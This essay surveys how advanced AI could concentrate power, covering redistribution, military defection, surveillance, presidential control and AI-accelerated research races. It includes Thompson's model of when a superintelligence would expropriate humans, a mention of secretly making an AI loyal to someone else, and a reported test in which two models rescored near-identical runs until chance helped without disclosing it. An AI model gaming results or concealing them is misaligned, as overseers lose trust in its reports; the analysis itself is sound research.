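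One is economic concentration. Governments racing against foreign rivals exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and back them with public money. Cheap capital lets those companies buy up suppliers and customers. A firm that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt itself around AI cannot easily go back, so its AI supplier can raise prices until it takes most of the firm's profit. A company that supplied much of a country's mental labour could also threaten to switch it off, which would be as powerful as a national strike. All this requires AI to stay expensive to build and hard to copy. Carvalho wrote days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and he accepts that the danger would shrink if small organisations could run AGI on their own machines.

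Mutual dependence between classes can end without concentration. A feudal lord took most of what his peasants grew, but he needed them to farm the estate, and custom bound him to them. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, and the state taxes its profits, its workers' pay and the things it buys. With advanced AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food, make its clothes and clean its house. It would no longer need workers or customers, and the state would have no transactions to tax. This is an extreme case, since even a very rich family would want chips, medicines and materials from elsewhere. But wealthy households could become partly self-sufficient, and the more they did so, the less reason they would have to care how everyone else lived.

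Carvalho's last process is a fall in human skill. An AI system that once matched the median entrant in programming contests later beat 85% of entrants. A teenager who hears about this has less reason to learn to program. If enough teenagers give up, the same system may beat 95% of the next generation without improving, and employers then have more reason to automate. The decline could spread, because people learn from colleagues and use one skill to acquire another. Carvalho's evidence is mostly about how people learn in general, and he acknowledges that AI currently raises productivity in several jobs. In the board game Go, human players improved by studying the program that had beaten their champion, but most of them, unlike programmers, don't learn in order to earn a salary.

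A loss of skill would undermine Restrepo's assurance about wages, because workers can fall back on the old economy only if they still know how to run it. After two generations of relying on AI, they might not have the engineers or farmers they would need.

### When a stronger party leaves something behind

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful. He asks when a superintelligence that cared nothing for people and wanted what they owned would stop short of taking everything. He draws on economists' work on bandits and autocrats, so his reasoning also applies to a small group of people who command AI.

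He begins with an AI that wants zinc and can buy it or steal it. It would rather steal than buy, but would rather buy than be punished for stealing. People will punish it only if letting the theft pass would leave them worse off than punishing it. If so, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc; otherwise, it steals it.

Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish, but gives it rivals that rule other territories. If it takes everything, people flee to a rival that takes less. It may therefore take a moderate amount to keep them. He then removes the rivals. An AI that rules everybody still has something to lose, because people who expect to lose everything produce very little. In both situations the AI holds back if

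δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Here S is what the AI gains by taking everything in the first year, s is what it can take in each later year after people have fled or stopped producing, and T is what it gets every year from moderate taxation. δ is the weight it gives next year's income relative to this year's. If S is 100, s is 20 and T is 50, the AI prefers taxation when δ is at least 50 ÷ 80, or 0.625. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. He warns that engineers who make AI short-sighted, hoping to keep it from seeking power, might produce a more destructive thief.

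In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. Thompson bases this strategy on research about bandits in precolonial west central Africa. It works only if the AI cannot force people to produce. He treats slavery separately, arguing that a patient owner would keep slaves healthy and educated if that made them more productive, though this would still be a catastrophe for the people enslaved.

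Every version assumes that people make something the AI wants. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote using comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at mining zinc, it might gain more by using its computing power to design tiny machines and leaving the mining to people. Comparative advantage explains why two parties gain from trade when each keeps what it owns, but it doesn't give the stronger party a reason to let the weaker one keep its land.

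The formula misses the effect of human output losing its value, because S, s and T all shrink together and the required patience stays the same. It omits the value of the land, energy and minerals that people use. Suppose the AI could earn 10 a year by using these itself. While people pay 50 a year in tax, it gains more by keeping them. If their output loses 99% of its value, the tax falls to 0.5 a year and the AI gains 9.5 a year by removing them. Patience then makes the AI more willing to remove people, because a patient AI would accept a larger one-off cost to collect that gain for ever.

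Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and would try harder to pay as the harm grew. But however desperate they were, they might have nothing the AI would accept. A human ruler might be kinder, because he may value company or admiration, or have a conscience. His subjects would then depend on his character and his successors'.

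### What would keep the payments coming

Supporting everyone might cost rulers little, since a tiny fraction of a much larger economy could keep people comfortable. But *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that even great abundance is finite, so there would still be competing uses for the money. A ruler competing with another state might be unwilling to spend even 1% of the economy on people's support.

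Growiec and colleagues survey schemes for sharing the income, and their framework shows which could keep up with the economy. They expect that once AI can do every essential task, software will be plentiful and physical capital, such as chips and robots, will be scarce, so nearly all income will go to the owners of that capital. A token tax, a charge on the units of text that AI models process, would then bring in less and less relative to the economy. This is a problem for the proposal in *Position*, which urges governments to pass token taxes now, before they lose any reason to help their citizens. In practice the price of a token includes the cost of chips and electricity, so the tax would probably hold up better than the framework implies.

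A basic income funded by taxes on capital could last longer if the payment rises as fast as capital income. Growiec and colleagues note that owners would have an incentive to lobby for slower increases. Such lobbying could succeed almost unnoticed. Suppose a basic income starts at 20% of capital income, and capital income then grows by 10% a year while the payment grows by 7%. After 50 years the payment would be nearly 30 times larger, without ever being cut, but it would amount to only 5% of capital income.

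Universal basic capital avoids this problem by giving everyone a right to a share of capital income, so payments rise automatically with it. It also gives owners fewer chances to hide profits or move them abroad, although either scheme would work better with international agreement, according to the survey. One proposal would base companies' contributions on their sales in each country, which are harder to move than their headquarters. Another would have governments sell permits to build robots or data centres and share out the proceeds.

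Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their shares of basic capital, or ownership would become concentrated again. They do not discuss the political risk this creates. A share that nobody can sell exists only as an entry in a register, and whoever controls the register can alter it. Still, taking everyone's shares would be more visible than letting a payment fall behind, so it might provoke more resistance.

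Governments that face similar economic conditions already make very different choices about redistribution. *Crisis without Collapse* compares countries by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has it all. In 2019 the United States, Britain and Finland had almost identical inequality before taxes and benefits, at 0.505, 0.508 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, the figures were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. *Crisis without Collapse* describes the welfare state as a way of making promises last, but one that needs constant political effort. It also matters who receives the benefits. In 2021 the US Congress expanded payments to families with children, which lifted about 3.7 million children out of poverty, and then let the expansion lapse. Pensioners, who unlike children can vote, have never suffered a reversal on that scale.

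Laws can help recipients, but how much depends on what they protect. Alaska's constitution protects the savings in the state's oil fund but leaves the yearly dividend to ordinary politics. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but the legislature still paid far less than the old formula required. This happened peacefully, in a state that still needed its workers and held fair elections. If a government without those constraints cancelled its citizens' shares, their best hope might be that officials and police would refuse to carry out the order.

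## Force and administration without soldiers and officials

Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume found it surprising that a few people govern the many so easily when the many are always physically stronger. He concluded that rulers depend entirely on opinion. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor could drive unarmed subjects like animals, he wrote, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

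Hume used "opinion" to mean people's beliefs about whether a government serves the general interest, whether it has a right to rule, and who has a right to property. He argued that even a tyrant who rules by fear depends on people expecting others to obey him, because one man can hurt only the people within his reach. This makes the tyrant's power fragile, because a soldier who starts to doubt that his comrades will obey has less reason to obey too.

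People who receive orders can also delay them or tell others about them. If 200 people have to know about an unlawful order, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling a journalist, the chance that the order stays secret is less than 2% (0.98^200). If machines do most of the work and only ten people need to know, that chance is about 82%.

### When soldiers refuse

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to change a government, expel an occupier or win independence. It counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Defection multiplied the odds of success rather than failure by about 46 in nonviolent campaigns and by about two in violent ones, though the second increase could be due to chance.

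Stephan and Chenoweth estimate that security force defections multiply a campaign's odds of success by 46. They describe this as making success 46 times more likely, and Nepstad (2016) repeats the phrase in *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics*, but the probability cannot rise that much when 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded overall. Leaving aside partial successes, a campaign with a one-in-three chance of success would have about a 96% chance if the security forces defected.

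Even that may overstate the effect. Soldiers sometimes abandon a government because it is already losing, and Stephan and Chenoweth accept that their data cannot establish which came first. Defections occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the book that grew out of the article and concluded that its data do not show a general advantage for peaceful campaigns. In *Data Projects*, Chenoweth lists an August 2026 reply, written with Stephan, whose title describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mainly about whether peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones, not about defection, but it is still a reason to distrust precise multiples.

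Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied 40 occasions between 1946 and 2014 when police had failed to contain mostly peaceful protests and a dictator needed the army. The army used large-scale violence in 19 cases, stayed in barracks or sided with the protesters in 15, and staged a coup in 6. In 13 of the 15 cases where it refused to act against protesters, the ruler fell within a year. Five years later, the country was a democracy in 12 of those 15 cases, but in only 5 of the 19 where the army had attacked protesters.

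Violence also often failed to save the ruler, who fell within a year in 12 of those 19 cases. Usually his own allies turned against him. In Poland in 1970, soldiers and police crushed a shipyard workers' uprising, and the Communist Party leader's colleagues then removed him. In Venezuela in 1958, parts of the army attacked protesters while other parts mutinied. A dictator with a perfectly obedient army would still have to worry about his colleagues, though they would be less dangerous if they could not bring soldiers with them.

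Croissant and colleagues found little sign that soldiers hold back when protesters resemble their own families. In 15 of the 19 cases of repression, the protesters came from many parts of society and were not very different from the soldiers.

Rulers have done better by choosing who serves. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy recruited Sunni soldiers from abroad to control a mostly Shia population. Where rulers had filled senior posts or key units with people from their own ethnic group, sect or region, the army attacked protesters in 11 of 17 cases, compared with 19 of 40 overall. Setting up rival forces to watch the army worked less well, and the army attacked protesters in 12 of 28 such cases. Other studies of such measures have conflicting results. In one, summarised by Peace Science Digest, the likelihood of defection fell from 76% to 14% where countries divided their security forces into more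 specialised bodies. *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) found that defection was more likely where rulers had taken many precautions against their own forces. Machines that reliably obeyed would give a ruler a guarantee of obedience that careful recruitment never has.

Machines that replace soldiers and police would also end quieter kinds of disobedience. A policeman can help a protest without openly taking its side, by arriving late or pretending not to recognise a neighbour. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns make members of the security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support. Desertion and changing sides were more common in violent campaigns.

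Chenoweth and Shay found in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had declined since 2001, well before governments had capable AI.

### What machines would change

Surveillance used to require many people. The economist Lionel Page notes in *AI and democracy* (2026) that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants towards the end, for a population of about 16 million. That was roughly one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants.

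By a rough calculation, AI could cut the cost of reading everything those 16 million people say and write to less than $1.50 per person a year. Suppose each person speaks and writes 20,000 words a day, and an AI model can read a million words for 20 cents. Reading everything would then cost $64,000 a day, or about $23 million a year. Collecting the words would cost more, but people already carry microphones and write to one another through services run by a few large companies.

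Although the Stasi knew who East Germany's dissidents were, the army stayed in its barracks in 1989 and the government fell. But AI surveillance could let police find organisers before a protest grows large, which governments had failed to do in all 40 cases that Croissant and colleagues studied.

Punishment can also require fewer people. Police officers have to find and arrest a protester, and some may be reluctant. A government that controls payment and travel systems can freeze her bank account or cancel her train ticket with a command. If software issues the command automatically, no official has to decide to do it.

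Armed machines would remove the need to persuade people to shoot. To get soldiers to fire on protesters, governments have often sent in troops with no ties to the area. In 1980 South Korea's ruler sent soldiers from his home region to suppress protests in Kwangju, in a rival region, and hundreds of people died. A drone operator can work from anywhere, and one operator might eventually supervise hundreds of drones. If the drones select targets themselves, a government could attack a crowd after telling only a few people.

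A government that used obedient machines for repression would still have to deal with the public reaction. In November 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people at a funeral procession in East Timor. A British film-maker recorded the massacre, and the footage caused outrage abroad and strengthened the independence movement. Using obedient machines instead of troops would not have prevented this reaction. A government could try to suppress such footage, or claim that it was made with AI.

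Clerical work matters because most government power consists of deciding who gets a licence, a pension or a tax bill. Even simple software can remove the check that officials provide. In the late 2010s, Australia's welfare agency used a program that estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and that issued debt notices without an official checking each one. Under this scheme, known as Robodebt, the agency unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people. Some staff objected, but the program could keep issuing notices without their agreement.

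### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed evidence that AI helps a government control its people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses a database of news reports to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest (protests, political demands and threats such as boycotts) between 2014 and 2020. It combines these with 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. The contracts that went to any of 7,837 companies producing facial recognition AI show which local police forces and other security agencies bought the technology, and when.

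Security agencies bought more of it after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. But something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When there are protests elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city also gather, but it has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy. A statistical procedure selected the best predictors of unrest from combinations of 18 weather measures and an indicator of unrest elsewhere. Unrest that these predictors explained raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

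Finding out whether the technology worked was harder. Agencies bought it where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how places responded to weather that usually makes unrest more likely. In prefectures with one standard deviation more facial recognition AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where agencies had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect was smaller by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals, banks and schools also made no clear difference, so the results are less likely to merely reflect richer or better-run places.

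Police departments that bought surveillance AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their recruits took desk jobs. This is some evidence that the technology already reduces a government's need for police on the street.

The companies benefited as well. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these products were for commercial customers. The companies also became more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other, because the government pays for technology that helps it stay in power, and the payments help companies improve the technology.

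The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. With all the statistical controls, the margin of error runs from about 2% to 54%. Unlike the weather, the purchases were a choice, so places that bought more AI may also have tightened control in ways that the study did not measure. News reports may miss some incidents, although the results were similar for types of unrest that censors probably treat differently. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

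This was also a study of older, narrow AI, which could match faces but not follow a conversation or plan an investigation. Page was still using it as evidence in October 2026. The study probably understates what a government could do with current AI, though we can only guess by how much.

### A president without human limits

In a democracy, automation could also weaken officials' ability to resist an elected leader. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* starts from the fact that people carry out a US president's orders, and that they sometimes resist because their incentives differ from his. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and resigned. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals showed the country that something was wrong.

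In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI removes the human limits that constrained earlier expansions of presidential power. Lincoln used the telegraph to centralise military command, and later presidents used radio and television to speak directly to the public, but each still had limited time and depended on subordinates. DiNapoli (2026) quotes him as saying that the real constraint on presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional". The paper's title refers to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the US Constitution gives the president control over the whole executive branch. Even if courts accept the theory, one person cannot direct the work of about two million civilian employees, but AI might be able to do so on the president's behalf.

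This is the last of Rozenshtein's five mechanisms. The other four, listed in the abstract of his paper for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), are new emergency powers to deal with AI crises, near-perfect automated enforcement of the law, AI-driven propaganda and weaker oversight of national security. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Executive Functions, he discusses how automated systems might act as a presidential "oracle" across government. An official deciding on a permit could then ask the system what the president would want, and thousands of other officials could do the same that day without the president knowing about any of the cases.

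Automated enforcement may be dangerous because it could make selective prosecution easier. Nearly everyone breaks some rule about tax, traffic or paperwork, and most people get away with it because there are few inspectors. If software detected every breach, the government could not sensibly punish everyone, so somebody would have to decide whom to forgive. A president who controlled that decision could prosecute his critics for offences they really had committed.

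Rozenshtein's case is stronger for some mechanisms than for others. A president can gain emergency powers only if Congress grants them, or if Congress and the courts tolerate the president taking them. Congress and the courts could also use AI, for instance to search millions of government decisions for signs of bias. An automated system can keep a complete record of the instructions it receives, including ones a president might otherwise have given a loyal aide in private. For that record to limit the president, someone outside the executive branch would need the right to see it.

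There is also a democratic argument for obedience, because officials who can resist an unlawful order can also obstruct a lawful one from a president elected to change things. A system trained to refuse only unlawful orders might in principle preserve the useful kind of resistance. But civil servants also slow down orders that are lawful but foolish, and such a system would carry those out at once.

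### How much governments have automated

US agencies are adopting AI quickly. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees them for the president, told them to speed up adoption and remove obstacles to it. By 13 April 2026 the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, including 1,818 in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The total is a poor measure of how much power has moved from officials to machines, because a translation tool and a system that rejects benefit claims would each count as one use, though only the second replaces someone's judgement about a citizen.

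Armed forces have automated many tasks but still need large numbers of people. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and aerial drones and no infantry, but soldiers operated the machines remotely. Once a person has chosen a target, some drones in that war can follow it by themselves for the last part of the flight, so jamming the radio link does not stop them. The US military's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every strike.

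Machines will probably be able to terrorise a population well before they can police one. Troops facing protesters have to tell organisers from bystanders, clear streets, guard buildings and hold prisoners, often for weeks. Drones that can destroy a vehicle in battle cannot yet do most of this. But a ruler willing to kill indiscriminately might not need all of it, because the threat alone could keep people at home.

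### What citizens could gain

Page also describes a more hopeful future in which AI strengthens citizens by making expertise cheap. People could use their own AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements. Politicians who expected this would have less reason to mislead. In an experiment with around 3,000 participants, people who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true information from false. But ordinary internet searches helped about as much, and they have been available for decades without making politicians noticeably more honest.

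AI could also monitor governments. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched a project to examine the expense claims of members of parliament. Few volunteers would have the patience to read thousands of receipts, but the project's software, Rosie, flags suspicious claims and publishes them for anyone to check. Rosie can examine only the records the government releases, however, and the project relies on voters, journalists or prosecutors to act on what it finds.

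Page recognises that his hopeful scenario works only if AI agents serve the people who use them, and if competition and transparency keep AI companies from biasing what those agents say. Even then, people need a way to act on what they learn. A voter who catches a minister lying can help to remove him at the next election, but someone who catches a dictator lying needs other people to act with her, and the surveillance in Page's darker scenario is designed to prevent that. Easier access to expertise therefore seems likely to improve countries that already have fair elections, and much less likely to free those that do not.

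### Depending on the people who run the machines

A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with AI still depends on whoever builds and maintains it. This group may be smaller than the one it replaces, but it is not necessarily weaker. Roman emperors relied on the Praetorian Guard for protection, and in AD 193 the guards murdered one emperor and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

The ruler's position depends on how long the machines can run without outside help. If a government rents AI that runs on a company's computers, the company can set conditions or cut off access. The US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models shows that a supplier may try to do this. A government that runs its own copy of a model on its own computers is safer because the supplier cannot switch it off. It would still need replacement chips, spare parts for its drones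 and engineers who could repair the software after an enemy found a weakness. Countries that could not provide these themselves would depend on foreign suppliers.

A ruler could try to protect himself by using several suppliers, or by dividing the work so that no team understands the whole system. Dictators have used the same methods on their armies, and in both cases people who cannot cooperate do their jobs less well. An engineer could also secretly make the AI loyal to someone else, which could be harder to detect than a general's disloyalty.

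A ruler's reliance on engineers instead of soldiers would not necessarily help the public. Engineers could refuse to maintain a system that shoots protesters, and a few hundred acting together might achieve what once took a mutiny. But they could also ask for money or a share of power, or use the system to stage their own coup. If AI learned to repair and improve itself, the ruler would no longer need engineers either.

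## How a lead in AI could become power over rival companies and countries

The leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of one another for about two years, and customers can switch between their models fairly easily. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models and studies how fast they are improving, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a lead of the same few months could become an enormous gap in ability once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

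### How months become years

Suppose one company reaches the point where AI makes its overall progress ten times faster, and its nearest rival gets there three months later. In those three months the leader makes as much progress as it would have in 30 months at the old pace. AI has improved a lot in less time than that. In early 2023 the best models did little better than guess at hard science questions, and by early 2025, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they were outscoring people with doctorates.

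If one company is three months ahead of a rival and both are progressing at ten times the old pace, the rival will match the leader's present model in three months, but by then the leader will have made another two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace. The gap in ability is roughly the lead in time multiplied by the leader's speed. At double the old pace, a three-month lead is worth only six months of progress, which would not change much. If the pace keeps rising, the gap in ability keeps widening even if the lead stays at three months.

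Cotra thinks a lead in AI would bring power because people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software developers already need it to find and fix flaws before attackers with AI exploit them, and auditors, police forces and armies may come to need it for similar reasons. If one company's model were far ahead of every other, people would have to rely on that model for protection against the model itself. A government that bought it would depend on a single supplier for its army and police, and the supplier might have trained the model to put the company's orders first. The company could instead keep the model to itself and use it as a vast automated workforce to design weapons. Both possibilities depend on how sharply research speeds up. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law.

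A reader of the essay replied that governments were more likely to nationalise AI companies, wholly or in part. That seems right wherever the state is strong, because a company's staff and data centres are in some government's territory, and soldiers can quickly occupy a data centre. But nationalisation would only transfer the lead to whoever runs the government, and other countries would still be just as far behind.

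### A country that outgrows the rest

A country could also turn a lead in AI into sheer economic size. Take one that produces a quarter of world output, as the United States does, and suppose that AI lets it grow by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. Its output starts at one-third of the rest of the world's, and that ratio rises each year by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.262. The country therefore reaches half of world output after n years, where

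(1/3) × 1.262ⁿ = 1,

which gives n ≈ 4.7. It reaches 90%, or nine times the output of everyone else, after about 14 years. By then its own economy would be about 41 times larger. The rest of the world would be about 50% richer than today and would have a tenth of the total. The arithmetic is the same whether the leading country is a democracy or an autocracy.

No large economy has sustained growth near 30%, and even the East Asian booms ran at about a third of that. The result also depends heavily on how long other countries keep growing at 3%. If they start growing at 30% after two years, the leader's share of the world economy stops rising at about 35%, and if they take five years, it stops at about 52%. So to dominate the world economy this way, a country has to stop the technology from spreading, or stay so far ahead that what spreads is always out of date.

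### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports as its main finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure is uncertain. The factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

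A doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She had no part in METR's investigation and did not see the redacted material. AI models improve because companies use more compute and find better methods. If each contributed half of past progress, doubling the overall pace without faster growth in compute would require finding better methods three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, tripling the pace with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

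In the same model, AI progress would have to be ten times as fast for three months to equal two and a half years at the old pace. If compute grew no faster than before, methods would have to improve 19 times as fast. That would take 361 times as much research labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. AI might supply this labour if research effort grew 25-fold a year, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects. But the model assumes that extra labour always helps, however little compute each worker has.

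The doubling at Anthropic has a plainer possible explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, points out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up similarly that year, when the company introduced models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up about twofold once, and Anthropic may simply have done so later. Nobody proposed in 2024 that AI coding assistants had caused OpenAI's speedup, because the assistants weren't good enough. The redacted evidence may answer this objection, but outsiders can't tell.

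OpenAI's records also show an acceleration in pretraining, the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

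gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, blames a backlog. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in much those terms, and the date fits the bend in the curve. If that is the whole story, the fast decline should soon slow down. Loss also misses a good deal of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of later training. The loss data are good evidence that something changed at OpenAI this year, and poor evidence that AI caused it.

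AI has done less well in tests of whether it can do research on its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but this fell to 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and neither openly reported doing so. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human technique still could not fully match it.

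This was a single task, and the comparison is harsher on the AI than it looks, because Epoch AI chose a technique that had worked. Human researchers starting from scratch with the same computing budget would often fail too. The dishonest write-ups are a more serious problem, because a person has to check everything, which takes up much of the time the AI saves.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a tool can make a researcher several times faster at writing code and running experiments and still be unable to complete a project alone. AI probably does speed up Anthropic's work, though it is less certain that it doubles the pace. Nobody has yet measured a speed-up close to the tenfold one used in the calculation.

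### What could hold a leader back

Whether the pace can get that high depends partly on chips. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, labour combines with compute to produce research, and research produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the first step now looks much stronger than he had believed and the second only slightly stronger. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. It does not test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. If the cap were five times the old pace, a three-month lead would be worth 15 months of progress at the old pace. Rivals would be at a disadvantage, but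 their position would not be close to hopeless.

Some improvements also help much only in very large training runs, so a company cannot discover their value from small experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large runs four times as efficient. Given how companies probably measure their progress, he expects this to slow a software intelligence explosion only a little, but he asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, say the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and call for experiments. The same caution seems right for every number in this area, including the tenfold figure.

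Turning a better model into physical power would take longer than improving the model. A company that designed a perfect drone in a week would still need motors, batteries, a factory and test flights. A three-month lead would leave very little time for this, and the company's government would probably notice. Cyberattacks don't need a factory, so they are the most likely way for a short lead to cause serious harm.

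Rivals also learn from the leader. Engineers change jobs, and a company can train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. But distillation requires access to the better model, so if the leader keeps its best model for internal use, rivals can distill only the models it sells. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when one includes its internal models as well as its public ones. Copying therefore works much less well against the secretive company in Cotra's darker scenario than against a company that wants customers.

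Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, claim that AI is not a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, like a city's water supply. The present market supports their claim, since several companies sell models of similar quality. The huge fixed cost of training a frontier model favours large firms, but aircraft makers also have huge fixed costs and more than one of them survives. However, the claim is about selling AI, and a company that stayed ahead by using its best model for research could pull away from its rivals in a market that would otherwise support several firms.

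The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a sudden leap is coming. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades because people and organisations took so long to adopt them. Owners had to rearrange their buildings before electric motors made factories much more productive. Hospitals likewise need years to learn when they can trust a model and to reorganise their work around it. If that pattern holds, a company with a much better model has a better product, but its rivals will have something similar long before most customers have made full use of either.

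In their newsletter, they have since applied the same caution to automated research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the usual benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with checkable answers. In its two case studies, AI agents tackled unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

The history of slow adoption is strong evidence that hospitals and tax offices will adopt AI slowly, but much weaker evidence about AI companies, which use their own models as soon as they work and need nobody's permission. Cotra's argument requires only that one company use AI heavily in its own laboratory, which is already happening, and then gain an advantage in a few fields such as hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a much stronger objection to the growth calculation, because an entire economy can grow by 30%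 a year only if nearly everyone in it changes how they work.

### Catching up

China is the country best placed to close a gap with the United States, and its main difficulty is a shortage of chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on its buildings to calculate how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used sales records for Huawei's chips to infer which ones were probably inside. They estimated that the data centre's capacity was equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000.

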